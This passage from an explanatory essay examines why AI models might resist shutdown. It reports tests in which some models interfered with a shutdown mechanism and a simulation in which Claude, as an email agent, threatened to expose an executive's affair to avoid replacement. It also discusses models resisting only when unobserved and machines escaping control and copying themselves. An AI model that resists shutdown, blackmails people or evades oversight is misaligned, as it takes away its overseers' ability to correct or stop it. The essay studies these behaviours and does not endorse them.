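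Such a rule would probably help, but rewarding a behavior doesn't guarantee that a machine learns the intended goal. A machine trained under the rule might learn to accept shutdown, or it might learn to resist only when it expects nobody to notice, because both would earn the same reward in training. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone tries to switch it off, it then has evidence that it is doing something wrong, and so a reason to allow the shutdown. On his account, too, a highly intelligent machine with a goal need not put its own survival first.

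### What tests of shutdown have found

Researchers have seen some models act as if they wanted to keep running. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, sometimes despite being told to allow the shutdown. In a simulation described by Human Progress, Claude played an email agent at a fictional company, discovered that an executive planned to replace it, and threatened to reveal the executive's affair.

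One explanation is that the models are imitating people. The simulation resembled a thriller, and almost every detail pointed towards blackmail. Human Progress notes that the executive's colleagues wrote about the coming shutdown as though a friend were about to be executed. A model that has learned to continue stories would probably continue this one with a desperate act. If so, the behaviour should change when the experimenters change the story, and largely disappear when they describe the shutdown as routine maintenance.

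Imitation explains less when the task is dull and the shutdown is undramatic. In those cases, the model may be reasoning from a goal, as Russell's robot does, and resisting shutdown because it can't finish its task if it stops running. If so, it should stop resisting once the task is done, or when it learns that another system will complete the task just as well.

Or the model may have a tendency that comes from training and involves no such reasoning. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, which often requires getting past obstacles such as missing files and programs that crash. Training therefore strengthens behavior that gets past obstacles, and the agent may then treat a shutdown mechanism as another obstacle. This tendency could persist even when another system was ready to take over, because it doesn't depend on the agent considering why it should stay on.

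Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time, such as the story, the unfinished task or the presence of a replacement. The model's written reasoning would also help, although it isn't always a reliable record of what produced the behaviour. The answer may differ between models, and more than one explanation can be true of the same behaviour. For example, a model might learn blackmail from fiction and then use it to protect a goal.

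None of the three explanations supports the claim that intelligence must grow out of a drive to survive. Imitation requires a model that already understands stories well enough to continue them. A trained tendency to get past obstacles comes from rewards for finishing work, not from any need of the model's own. Instrumental self-preservation also requires understanding first, since Russell's robot has no reason to protect itself until it knows what a switch does and how that would affect the coffee. The robot's self-preservation results from having intelligence and a goal, whereas bacteria protected themselves billions of years before intelligence evolved.

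Machines could acquire survival drives more like a bacterium's if they escaped human control and copied themselves. Human Progress compares this to domestic animals going feral, and predicts that after many generations the survivors would be as hardy as weeds and would resist being switched off. Selection would by then have given them a drive rooted in their own survival, but their ancestors would already have been proving theorems without it.
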